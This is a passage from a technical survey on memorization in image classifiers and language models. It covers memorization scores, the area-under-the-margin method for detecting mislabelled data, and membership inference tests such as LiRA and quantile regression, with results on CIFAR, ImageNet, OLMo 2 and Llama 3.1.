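To look for the predicted effect in real data, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of same-class images in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images, which accounted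 for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this benefit comes from the many near-duplicates across CIFAR-100's training and test sets, which made up almost all the pairs with an effect above 40 points. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate photographs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memorizing rare examples helps, though the benefit on photographs with no near-duplicate in the training set is probably less than 2.5 points.

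### A single network after interpolation

Torkamani and colleagues tested how well one network's outputs recover the published CIFAR-100 memorization scores. They trained a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 training images without data augmentation or weight decay. It reached 100% training accuracy and 74.3% validation accuracy. For each measure, they computed the rank correlation with the memorization score and counted how many of the 500 most memorized images were among the 500 it ranked as most memorized. A random set of 500 would include about five of them.

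| Measure | Rank correlation | Found among the 500 most memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.507 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Log loss | 0.507 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Output margin | −0.655 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Entropy | 0.661 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Magnitude potential ratio | −0.763 | 88 (17.6%) |

Memorized images tended to have lower confidence and smaller margins, but the simple measures missed more than 96% of the most memorized ones. A measure can correlate moderately with memorization over 50,000 images and still rank the top 1% poorly. The overlap figures may also somewhat understate how well the measures work, because if many images have memorization scores close to one, estimation error partly determines which 500 rank highest.

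Confidence and log loss must give the same ranking here. The network classifies every training image correctly, so its confidence equals the true-class probability p. Log loss is −log p, which falls as p rises. The two correlations therefore have the same size and opposite signs, and both measures find the same number of images.

Rounding may partly explain why the correlation is weaker for confidence than for the margin, since all images whose confidence rounds to exactly 1 are tied. The margin and entropy keep the small differences between these images, and their correlations are nearly equal in size.

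The magnitude potential ratio uses distances between images, with each image's logits as its coordinates. Two images a distance d apart have similarity e^(−td), where t is a positive number the researcher chooses. Each image in a reference set gets a weight such that the weighted similarities add up to one at every image in the set. The magnitude potential at any other point is the sum of the weighted similarities there. The ratio divides an image's potential from its own class by its potential from the whole dataset, leaving out the image itself. A low ratio means that the logits of the image's own class represent its logits poorly.

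For example, suppose one image of the same class is at 0 on a line, one image of another class is at 4, and t = 1. An image at 1 then has a ratio of 0.90, and an image at 3 has a ratio of 0.12.

This measure also has a scale problem, because doubling all the logits doubles every distance, which has the same effect as doubling t. Torkamani and colleagues chose t mainly by trial and error. The table shows results for t = 0.2, the best of five values, which still missed 412 of the 500 images. At t = 0.05, the correlation was −0.620, weaker than that of the margin. Someone without known memorization scores could not tell which value works best.

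### Why the final outputs reveal so little

The memorization score compares a network's accuracy on an example when trained with it and when trained without it, and a single network shows only one of these cases. If training always fits every label, accuracy with the example included is 100% for every example, so scores differ only because of how often networks would get each example right without having seen it. Some tests for training-set membership use reference models to provide the missing comparison.

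Training also reduces the remaining differences in the outputs. Under log loss, the examples with the smallest margins have the most influence on each step, so the margins of hard examples that the network has only just fitted tend to catch up with those of other examples.

An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that much of the information about which images a network memorized is lost before the last layer. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on 4,000 random subsets. This was 720 times faster per network than retraining whole networks, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others of the same class, so a new last layer could classify them correctly without training on them.

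### The area under the margin

Recording the outputs during training preserves differences that later disappear. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average an example's output margin over the training epochs:

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T)/T,

where M_t is the margin after epoch t and T is the number of epochs. AUM stands for area under the margin. (The similarly named area in the work of Banburski and colleagues covers all the training examples at one moment, whereas this one follows a single example over time.)

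Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on it pushes the network's prediction for that photograph toward "dog", while training on correctly labelled birds has the opposite effect. Early on, the correctly labelled birds usually have more effect because there are many of them, so the margin for "dog" is negative. Later the network memorizes the wrong label and the margin becomes positive. The margins below are invented for illustration.

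| Photograph | Margins at five epochs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 5.4 |
| Dog of an uncommon breed | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3.0 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | −4, −5, −3, 2, 7 | −0.6 |

The uncommon dog and the mislabelled bird both have a final margin of 7, but their average margins over training differ. Averaging also smooths out random changes between epochs. In one CIFAR-10 example, the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image crossed several times during training, while their running averages separated after the first few epochs.

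The AUM cutoff can't simply be zero, because up to 40% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore move a small random group of training examples into a made-up extra class. The network can fit these only by memorizing them, so they behave much like mislabelled examples. Any other example with an AUM at or below the group's 99th percentile counts as mislabelled. They stop training before the first cut in the learning rate, because the network has not yet memorized most of the difficult examples by then. They then repeat the process with a different group in the extra class to check the examples from the first group.

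Because the cutoff comes from the same network, doubling the logits at every epoch doubles the cutoff and every AUM value, so the same examples fall below the cutoff.

The next table gives test error for a 32-layer ResNet after removing the examples the method identified. "Random" means each wrong label was drawn at random. "Systematic" means all mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label.

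| Data and wrong labels | All examples | After removal | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 62.5% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% systematic | 23.7% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | 43.7% | 41.3% | 10.8% |

The method nearly failed when 40% of labels were systematically wrong. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a fairly high score on every bird. The mislabelled birds then have larger margins than the examples in the invented class, so the method misses most of them.

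With the original CIFAR-100 labels, removing the 13% of images with the lowest AUM reduced test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorized CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy. The networks differed, but the two results are compatible because a low AUM mainly selects images whose labels conflict with those of similar images, while a high memorization score also selects rare images with correct labels. Deleting every memorized example would therefore be a poor way to clean a dataset.

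Other measures taken during training are meant to approximate the memorization score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one that averages each example's log loss over all epochs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses a measure of how late in training the network learns each example. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from Feldman and Zhang's method, although the setup differed from the ResNet-50 test.

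### Wrong labels on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST for 200 epochs. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random incorrect ones. When 20% were wrong, the network still predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled images after five epochs. Memorization began around epoch 11, and by the end of training it predicted the assigned wrong label for 98% of them.

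To measure how much the network had learned about the wrong labels, they used

memorization information = I(prediction; given label | true class) / H(given label | true class).

H is the uncertainty about an image's given label that remains when its true class is known. I is the part of that uncertainty that the network's prediction removes. The ratio I/H is 0 if the predictions remove none of the uncertainty and 1 if they remove all of it. With 20% wrong labels, H was 0.939 and I was 0.880, so the ratio was 0.94.

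After 200 epochs, memorization information was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. Baygorrea and Gomes also measured it on test images that were given random wrong labels after training, so the network could not have memorized those labels. It was between 0.014 and 0.031 there, and they attribute these small values to the bias of estimates from finite samples. The contrast is clear evidence that the network had stored particular labels. However, the measure was close to what the accuracies on correctly labelled and mislabelled training images already imply. It also requires knowing the true classes and describes the whole network instead of single images.

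Baygorrea and Gomes also tested whether simple scores could find the mislabelled images. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a mislabelled image is scored as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. They averaged the scores over the first 10 or 50 epochs, except for prediction changes and variance, which measure how much the outputs changed over those epochs.

| Score | 20% wrong, 10 epochs | 20% wrong, 50 epochs | 80% wrong, 10 epochs | 80% wrong, 50 epochs |
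|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the given label | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 72.2% |
| Confidence | 69.0% | 88.9% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| Entropy | 69.3% | 83.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% |
| Top probability minus runner-up | 68.7% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| Prediction changes | 55.4% | 92.8% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| Variance of the softmax values | 61.9% | 96.9% | 43.8% | 58.9% |

Log loss over the first ten epochs did best because it compares the prediction with the given label before the network has memorized many wrong labels. With 80% wrong labels, including later epochs reduced its AUROC from 97.7% to 72.2%. The other scores ignore the given label, so they can miss a mislabelled 3 that the network confidently classifies as a 3. With 20% wrong labels, these scores improved over 50 epochs, probably because the network's predictions on mislabelled images changed as it memorized them.

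These results come from one simple architecture and artificial label errors. Real annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and these errors are harder to tell apart from rare but correctly labelled images.

### Reducing memorization with random-label heads

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* measures memorization with an extra output layer, or head. Each training image gets a second, random label that stays fixed during training. The head is trained to predict this label from the network's features, while the rest of the network trains only on the real classes. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the head can predict them only if the features identify individual images. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although there were 100,000 possible labels.

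The researchers then added a penalty that trained the features to make the head fail. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell but test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty left a convolutional network's training accuracy unchanged and lowered its test accuracy. The same happened with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, so the difference seems to come from the data rather than the architecture.

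The proposed explanation resembles Feldman's. With plenty of examples, suppressing details of individual images makes the network rely on features that hold for the whole class. With too few, the shared features may be accidental, and resemblance to one memorized image can be a better guide. Several further experiments support this:

- On smaller subsets of ImageNet, the networks memorized more, but the penalty no longer improved test accuracy.
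- When some ImageNet labels were wrong, the penalty substantially improved test accuracy.
- On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.
- On a version of CIFAR-100 without near-duplicates between the training and test sets, the penalty did less harm.

The gain on ImageNet may not have come from less memorization in the network as a whole. The penalty acted on the last layer, and heads attached to several earlier layers became better at predicting the random labels. When the researchers penalized all 12 layers, heads throughout the network predicted them less well, but test accuracy did not improve. They suggest that early layers may need details of individual images to build useful features.

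## Comparing outputs between members and non-members

A membership test uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training set. Privacy researchers developed these tests as attacks. If a model was trained only on records of patients with one disease, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The tests also measure overfitting, because they can succeed only if the model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

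### From the generalization gap to a membership test

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership testing as a game. Someone trains a model, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a training example (a member) or a new example from the same source (a non-member). The tester sees the example, its label and the model's output, and guesses whether the example is a member. The tester's advantage is the true-positive rate (the share of members called members) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members called members).

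Balanced accuracy is the average of the tester's accuracy on members and on non-members. It equals one half plus half the advantage, so random guessing scores 50%.

A very simple rule is to guess "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct. Its true-positive rate is the training accuracy and its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, which gives

balanced accuracy = ½ × (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × generalization gap.

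The rule therefore achieves a balanced accuracy of 60% on a network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy. It achieves 95% on the small Inception network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, which has a generalization gap of 90 points. The rule's advantage equals the generalization gap, which is also the average memorization score.

Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss with an upper limit B. If the tester guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, the advantage equals the gap in that loss divided by B. The correctness rule is the case in which a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

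The best possible test does at least as well as this result, and may do better by using more of the output than whether the prediction was right.

### The distance between two distributions

Suppose the tester instead guesses "member" whenever some score, such as the output margin, exceeds a threshold τ. Write F_in(τ) for the share of members with scores at or below τ, and F_out(τ) for the same share of non-members. The true-positive rate is 1 − F_in(τ) and the false-positive rate is 1 − F_out(τ), so

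advantage = F_out(τ) − F_in(τ).

The advantage at threshold τ is the vertical distance between the member and non-member cumulative distribution curves at τ. The best threshold is where the non-member curve is furthest above the member curve. The largest vertical distance between the curves, in either direction, is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

Suppose ten members have margins of 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and ten non-members have margins of −2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11.

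| Guess "member" if the margin exceeds | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage (points) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 55% |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 40 | 70% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 65% |

A positive margin means a correct prediction, so the top row is the correctness rule. The best margin threshold therefore always does at least as well as the gap implies.

This measure of overfitting also avoids the problem of logit scale, because doubling every logit leaves the distance between the margin curves unchanged. Log loss, true-class probability and log-odds rank examples identically, so all three give the same distance. Rescaling the logits can change that distance slightly if there are three or more classes.

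A rule with two cutoffs does better than a single threshold when members' scores cluster in the middle and non-members' scores spread to both sides. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) uses the total variation distance as an upper limit on the advantage of any test. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any single set of outcomes.

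Membership is much easier to test for groups of examples than for single ones. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) compared distributions of confidence and could tell from about 500 photographs whether a group came from ImageNet's training set or its validation set. To see whether the test could also detect cheating on benchmarks, they added some of the 50 validation images per class to the training data. It detected the leak with ten images per class, but not with five or fewer. *Dataset Inference* (2021) explains that the difference between training and test examples appears in averages over many examples, but varies too much to support a claim about one.

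### Low loss and easy examples

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows how misleading a loss threshold can be for single examples. The study trained a residual network on half of CIFAR-10 and kept the other 25,000 images as non-members. The network was trained with weight decay, data augmentation and early stopping, and reached 92% test accuracy with a train-test gap of only 8 points.

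Predicting membership from correctness alone gives a balanced accuracy of 54% on this network, by the formula above. A threshold on log loss gave 60%, so the cumulative loss distributions of members and non-members were about 20 points apart at that threshold, more than twice the accuracy gap.

Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where one would expect the guesses to be most reliable, "member" was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Among the 1% with the highest loss, "non-member" was always right. At false-positive rates below 20%, the loss threshold found no more members than random guessing would.

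Differences in difficulty explain this. A clear photograph of an aeroplane has a very low loss whether or not it was in the training set, because the training set contains thousands of similar photographs. The images with the lowest losses are therefore mostly easy ones. An unusual photograph may have a higher loss even after the network has trained on it, but its loss would have been far higher without that training. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* measured these differences by training 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing each image's losses with and without training on it. Some images were hard to predict when left out but easy to fit when included, while others were easy to predict but hard to fit closely.

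### The likelihood-ratio test

The study's own test, called LiRA, compares an example only with itself. It works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of the available data, so that each example is in half of the training sets.
2. For each reference model, compute the example's log-odds or output margin.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from models trained without it.
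4. Compute the same score on the model under test and divide its density under the "with" distribution by its density under the "without" distribution.
5. Guess "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

The table gives two invented photographs. Each distribution appears as its mean, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Photograph | Log-odds with training | Log-odds without training | Observed log-odds | Log loss | Ratio |
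|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9.2 (1) | 9.0 (1) | 10 | 0.00005 | 1.2 |
| Unusual | 5 (1) | −1 (2) | 5 | 0.0067 | 180 |

The unusual photograph's score is 180 times as likely if the model trained on it as if it did not, while the same ratio for the typical photograph is 1.2, which is almost no evidence of membership. A loss threshold still ranks the typical photograph as the more likely member, because the unusual photograph's loss is about 150 times as high.

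By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test finds the most members at any given false-positive rate. This holds exactly only when the tester knows the two distributions being compared. LiRA approximates them with normal curves and reduces the model to one score per example.

The memorization score compares only how often the two groups of models are right, while LiRA compares the full distributions of their log-odds. LiRA can therefore detect training on an example that both groups always classify correctly.

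### Gains at low false-positive rates

Balanced accuracy hides much of the improvement. A test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses randomly about the rest has a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, the same as a useless test that is right 50.05% of the time about each person. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at which random guessing would find 0.1% of members. "Own threshold" means an earlier method that subtracts a separate threshold from each example's loss, set midway between the example's mean loss in models trained on it and its mean loss in models trained without it.

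| Data | Test | Members found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | own threshold | 1.7% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | one loss threshold | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | own threshold | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 27.6% | 82.6% |

Adjusting for difficulty lowered balanced accuracy in the middle rows but made confident guesses possible. The study also added LiRA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. Per-example thresholds on the loss found 1.7% of members. Replacing loss with log-odds raised this to 1.9%, fitting normal distributions then raised it to 5.6%, and also testing flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. Without per-example thresholds, log-odds and extra copies found only 0.1%, no better than chance.

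A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the example and measures how unusual the observed score would be for a non-member. It found 7.1% of members. The reference models don't have to match the tested model exactly. When they were residual networks of a different size from the ResNet-34 being tested, the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%.

The researchers inserted 1,000 extra images into CIFAR-10's training set to see which examples the test exposes most. Images from ImageNet were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels were much easier. This is consistent with the finding that atypical and mislabelled images have high memorization scores.

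### Quantile regression

The main obstacle to using LiRA is the compute needed to train dozens or hundreds of reference models. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with one model that predicts how high a non-member's margin is likely to be.

They collect examples that were not in the training set, record the tested model's margin on each, and train a second model to predict a high quantile of the margin from the image. For a false-positive rate of 1%, this is the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of comparable non-members should exceed. They classify a new example as a member if its margin reaches the percentile predicted for it. The threshold is therefore higher for easy photographs than for difficult ones.

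The second model learns percentiles through an asymmetric penalty called pinball loss. At the 99th percentile, the loss penalizes predicting one unit too low 99 times as much as predicting one unit too high, so the average penalty is lowest when 1% of the margins lie above the prediction.

The method requires no knowledge of the tested model's architecture. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it found more members than LiRA at every false-positive rate, although Bertran and colleagues were able to run LiRA with at most eight reference models and took the results for 64 from the original study. On CIFAR-10, where less data was available for learning the percentiles, it beat the single threshold but not LiRA, whose thresholds had a lower pinball loss than the regression's. Training one extra model instead of several reference models also saves less work than it might seem, because the extra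 model is a deep network that needs considerable tuning.

### When membership evidence and the gap diverge

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020) tested many attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* and found that vulnerability closely followed the generalization gap. This relationship holds fairly well for average attack success, but much less well at low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* compared CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that had perfect training accuracy and generalization gaps of 10 and 35 points, respectively. The LiRA attack had higher average success on ImageNet, but at very low false-positive rates it found more members on CIFAR-10. Among CIFAR-10 networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable.

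*Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that lowers the loss at the worst point within a small distance of the current weights, instead of at the weights themselves, and it usually improves test accuracy. The table compares SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Texas-100 is a collection of patient records.

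| Data | Training method | Test accuracy | Members found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 92.3% | 8.8% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 93.1% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 67.7% | 27.0% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 69.1% | 31.0% | 84.1% |
| Texas-100 | SGD | 46.9% | 6.9% | 71.3% |
| Texas-100 | SAM | 49.2% | 8.2% | 72.0% |

If SAM and ordinary training fit the training data equally well, SAM gives a smaller gap but stronger evidence of membership. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SAM's outputs varying less on unseen examples. Ordinary training gives extremely high confidence to more non-members than SAM does, and a threshold mistakes these for members.

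Both changes can happen together. Suppose the log-odds in a two-class problem are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 for members and 3 for non-members, and only their common standard deviation changes.

| Standard deviation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 99.96% | 97.7% | 2.2 | 75% |

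With less spread, fewer non-members fall below zero, so test accuracy rises and the gap shrinks. But the two distributions also overlap less, which makes membership easier to detect.

SAM seems to increase memorization as well. On CIFAR-100, many images had higher memorization scores with SAM than with ordinary training, especially in the middle of the range. In the tiger class, these included close-ups of heads and tigers in water. According to Feldman's theory, a network benefits from memorizing rare but correctly labelled images like these. The scores for ordinary training came from previously published networks, so other differences in training may have contributed.

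*Parameters or Privacy* (2022) analyses a similar effect in a linear model with more parameters than training examples. As parameters are added, the variance of the model's outputs on test points shrinks, while their mean stays the same as for training points. The membership inference advantage falls to zero when the variance on test points equals the variance on training points, then rises toward 1 as the variance on test points shrinks further.

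Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can reveal membership almost perfectly with hardly any overfitting. In their construction, a dishonest developer uses secret keys to turn each training input into several meaningless inputs, assigns an answer to each, and builds a model that gives those answers. Anyone with the keys can then check whether an example was in the training set. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass this check by chance about once in a thousand tries. Ordinary inputs almost never trigger the hidden answers, so the generalization gap barely changes. Although the construction is deliberate sabotage, it shows that a small gap does not guarantee little memorization.

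### Hiding or smoothing the outputs

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) finds that membership tests are generally less effective when a model's owner releases less detailed outputs. It compares releasing all the softmax values, only the true-class probability, and only the set of classes whose probability exceeds a cutoff.

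None of these options changes the weights, so the model has memorized as much as before. Even if the model outputs only its predicted class, the correctness rule still has an advantage equal to the generalization gap. A tester can also submit altered copies of an example and see how often the prediction changes, because an overconfident model's predictions tend to be more stable around its training examples.

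Temperature scaling can mislead a tester in the same way. With two classes, dividing the logits by 4 would lower the log-odds of the unusual photograph in the LiRA example from 5 to 1.25. If the tester didn't apply the same temperature to the reference models, a likelihood ratio of 180 to 1 in favour of membership would become 300 to 1 against it. Doing so would restore the original result.

Li, Li and Ribeiro change the training itself by adding a penalty that makes the distribution of softmax values similar on training and validation data, which deliberately lowers training accuracy. This may reduce memorization, but similar distributions over the whole dataset don't rule out large differences for single examples. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee by limiting how much any one example can change the probability of any trained model. If ε is the limit on the logarithm of that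 change, Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership test can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. This bound is 10.5 points for ε = 0.1, but it exceeds 100 points for ε above 0.69 and then guarantees nothing.

### Reliability under realistic conditions

Most studies test equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, members may be rare, and then false positives matter more. If a share p of the candidates are members, the precision, meaning the share of flagged examples that really are members, is

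precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. LiRA's CIFAR-10 result of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of 99% when half the candidates are members, 90% when a tenth are, and 46% when one in a hundred is.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, applied this formula to 61 combinations of attack and dataset, covering 13 attacks. Only 16 combinations reached 95% precision when a tenth of the candidates were members. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used models with gaps above 10 points, and only seven used models that were neither overfitted nor far less accurate than the best available. No attack met all of the review's conditions on overfitting, accuracy, reliability and cost.

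Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership tests are a weak threat to privacy in realistic settings. Their objection to the amount of computation required applies less to developers, who already have the training data and may be able to train reference models to audit their own work. The shortage of tests on accurate, well-regularized models matters for both privacy attacks and audits.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision drops substantially on such models. At extremely low false-positive rates, the set of examples LiRA flagged also changed considerably between runs. The ranking of examples by likelihood ratio was more stable, so LiRA is better suited to ranking examples by risk than to identifying a few memorized ones from a single run.

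### Calibrated thresholds for text

Difficulty also matters for language models, which can complete a common phrase without having been trained on the passage it comes from. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages that cannot have been in the model's training data (*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, July 2026). They give the model the start of a passage and compute the probability that it continues with the exact original text.

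With 5,000 non-members and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest non-member probability, and a passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher. If a new non-member is comparable to the others, its probability is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001, so it has at most a 5 in 5,001 chance of exceeding the threshold. This guarantee does not require the probabilities to follow a normal distribution, but it fails if members and non-members differ in ways other than membership.

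The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff (members) and after it (non-members). Each prompt was 50 tokens long. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of members and 1.84% of non-members, so a match this short is poor evidence of memorization. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only non-member match was text that had probably been in the training data.

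They then applied a threshold to the probabilities themselves and subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of members above the threshold. This difference, which they called the "calibrated memorization rate", equals the membership advantage at that threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, it was 2.64% for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for 10-token ones, although exact matches were much more common for the 10-token continuations.

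Cooper and colleagues paired each book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. They set each pair's threshold for memorization at the highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the highest corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, which is high for ordinary prose. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Because each title had only one comparison book, the false-positive rate of these thresholds is unknown.

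Most of that memorized text would never appear in normal use. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% certainty. Within 100,000 attempts, the model could reliably reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Searching a model's answers for copied text can therefore miss most of the memorized text that can be detected from its probabilities.

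### Weak average signals in large models

Jebreel and colleagues cite two studies in which membership tests barely beat random guessing on large models trained on large, varied datasets. Training in a single pass would help explain such results, because each text affects only one update. The model's loss on that text should later differ little from its loss on similar unseen text.

More passes over the training data do not necessarily make a simple loss threshold work. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a small GPT-2 model was trained for 20 passes over half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A loss threshold had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, while LiRA reached 65.6%. The loss threshold missed the membership signal because sentences differ in difficulty.

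A model may also have memorized some passages even when the result is near 50%. The calibrated rate of 2.64% for OLMo 2 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of only 51.3%, but with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 96% of the passages above that threshold would be members.
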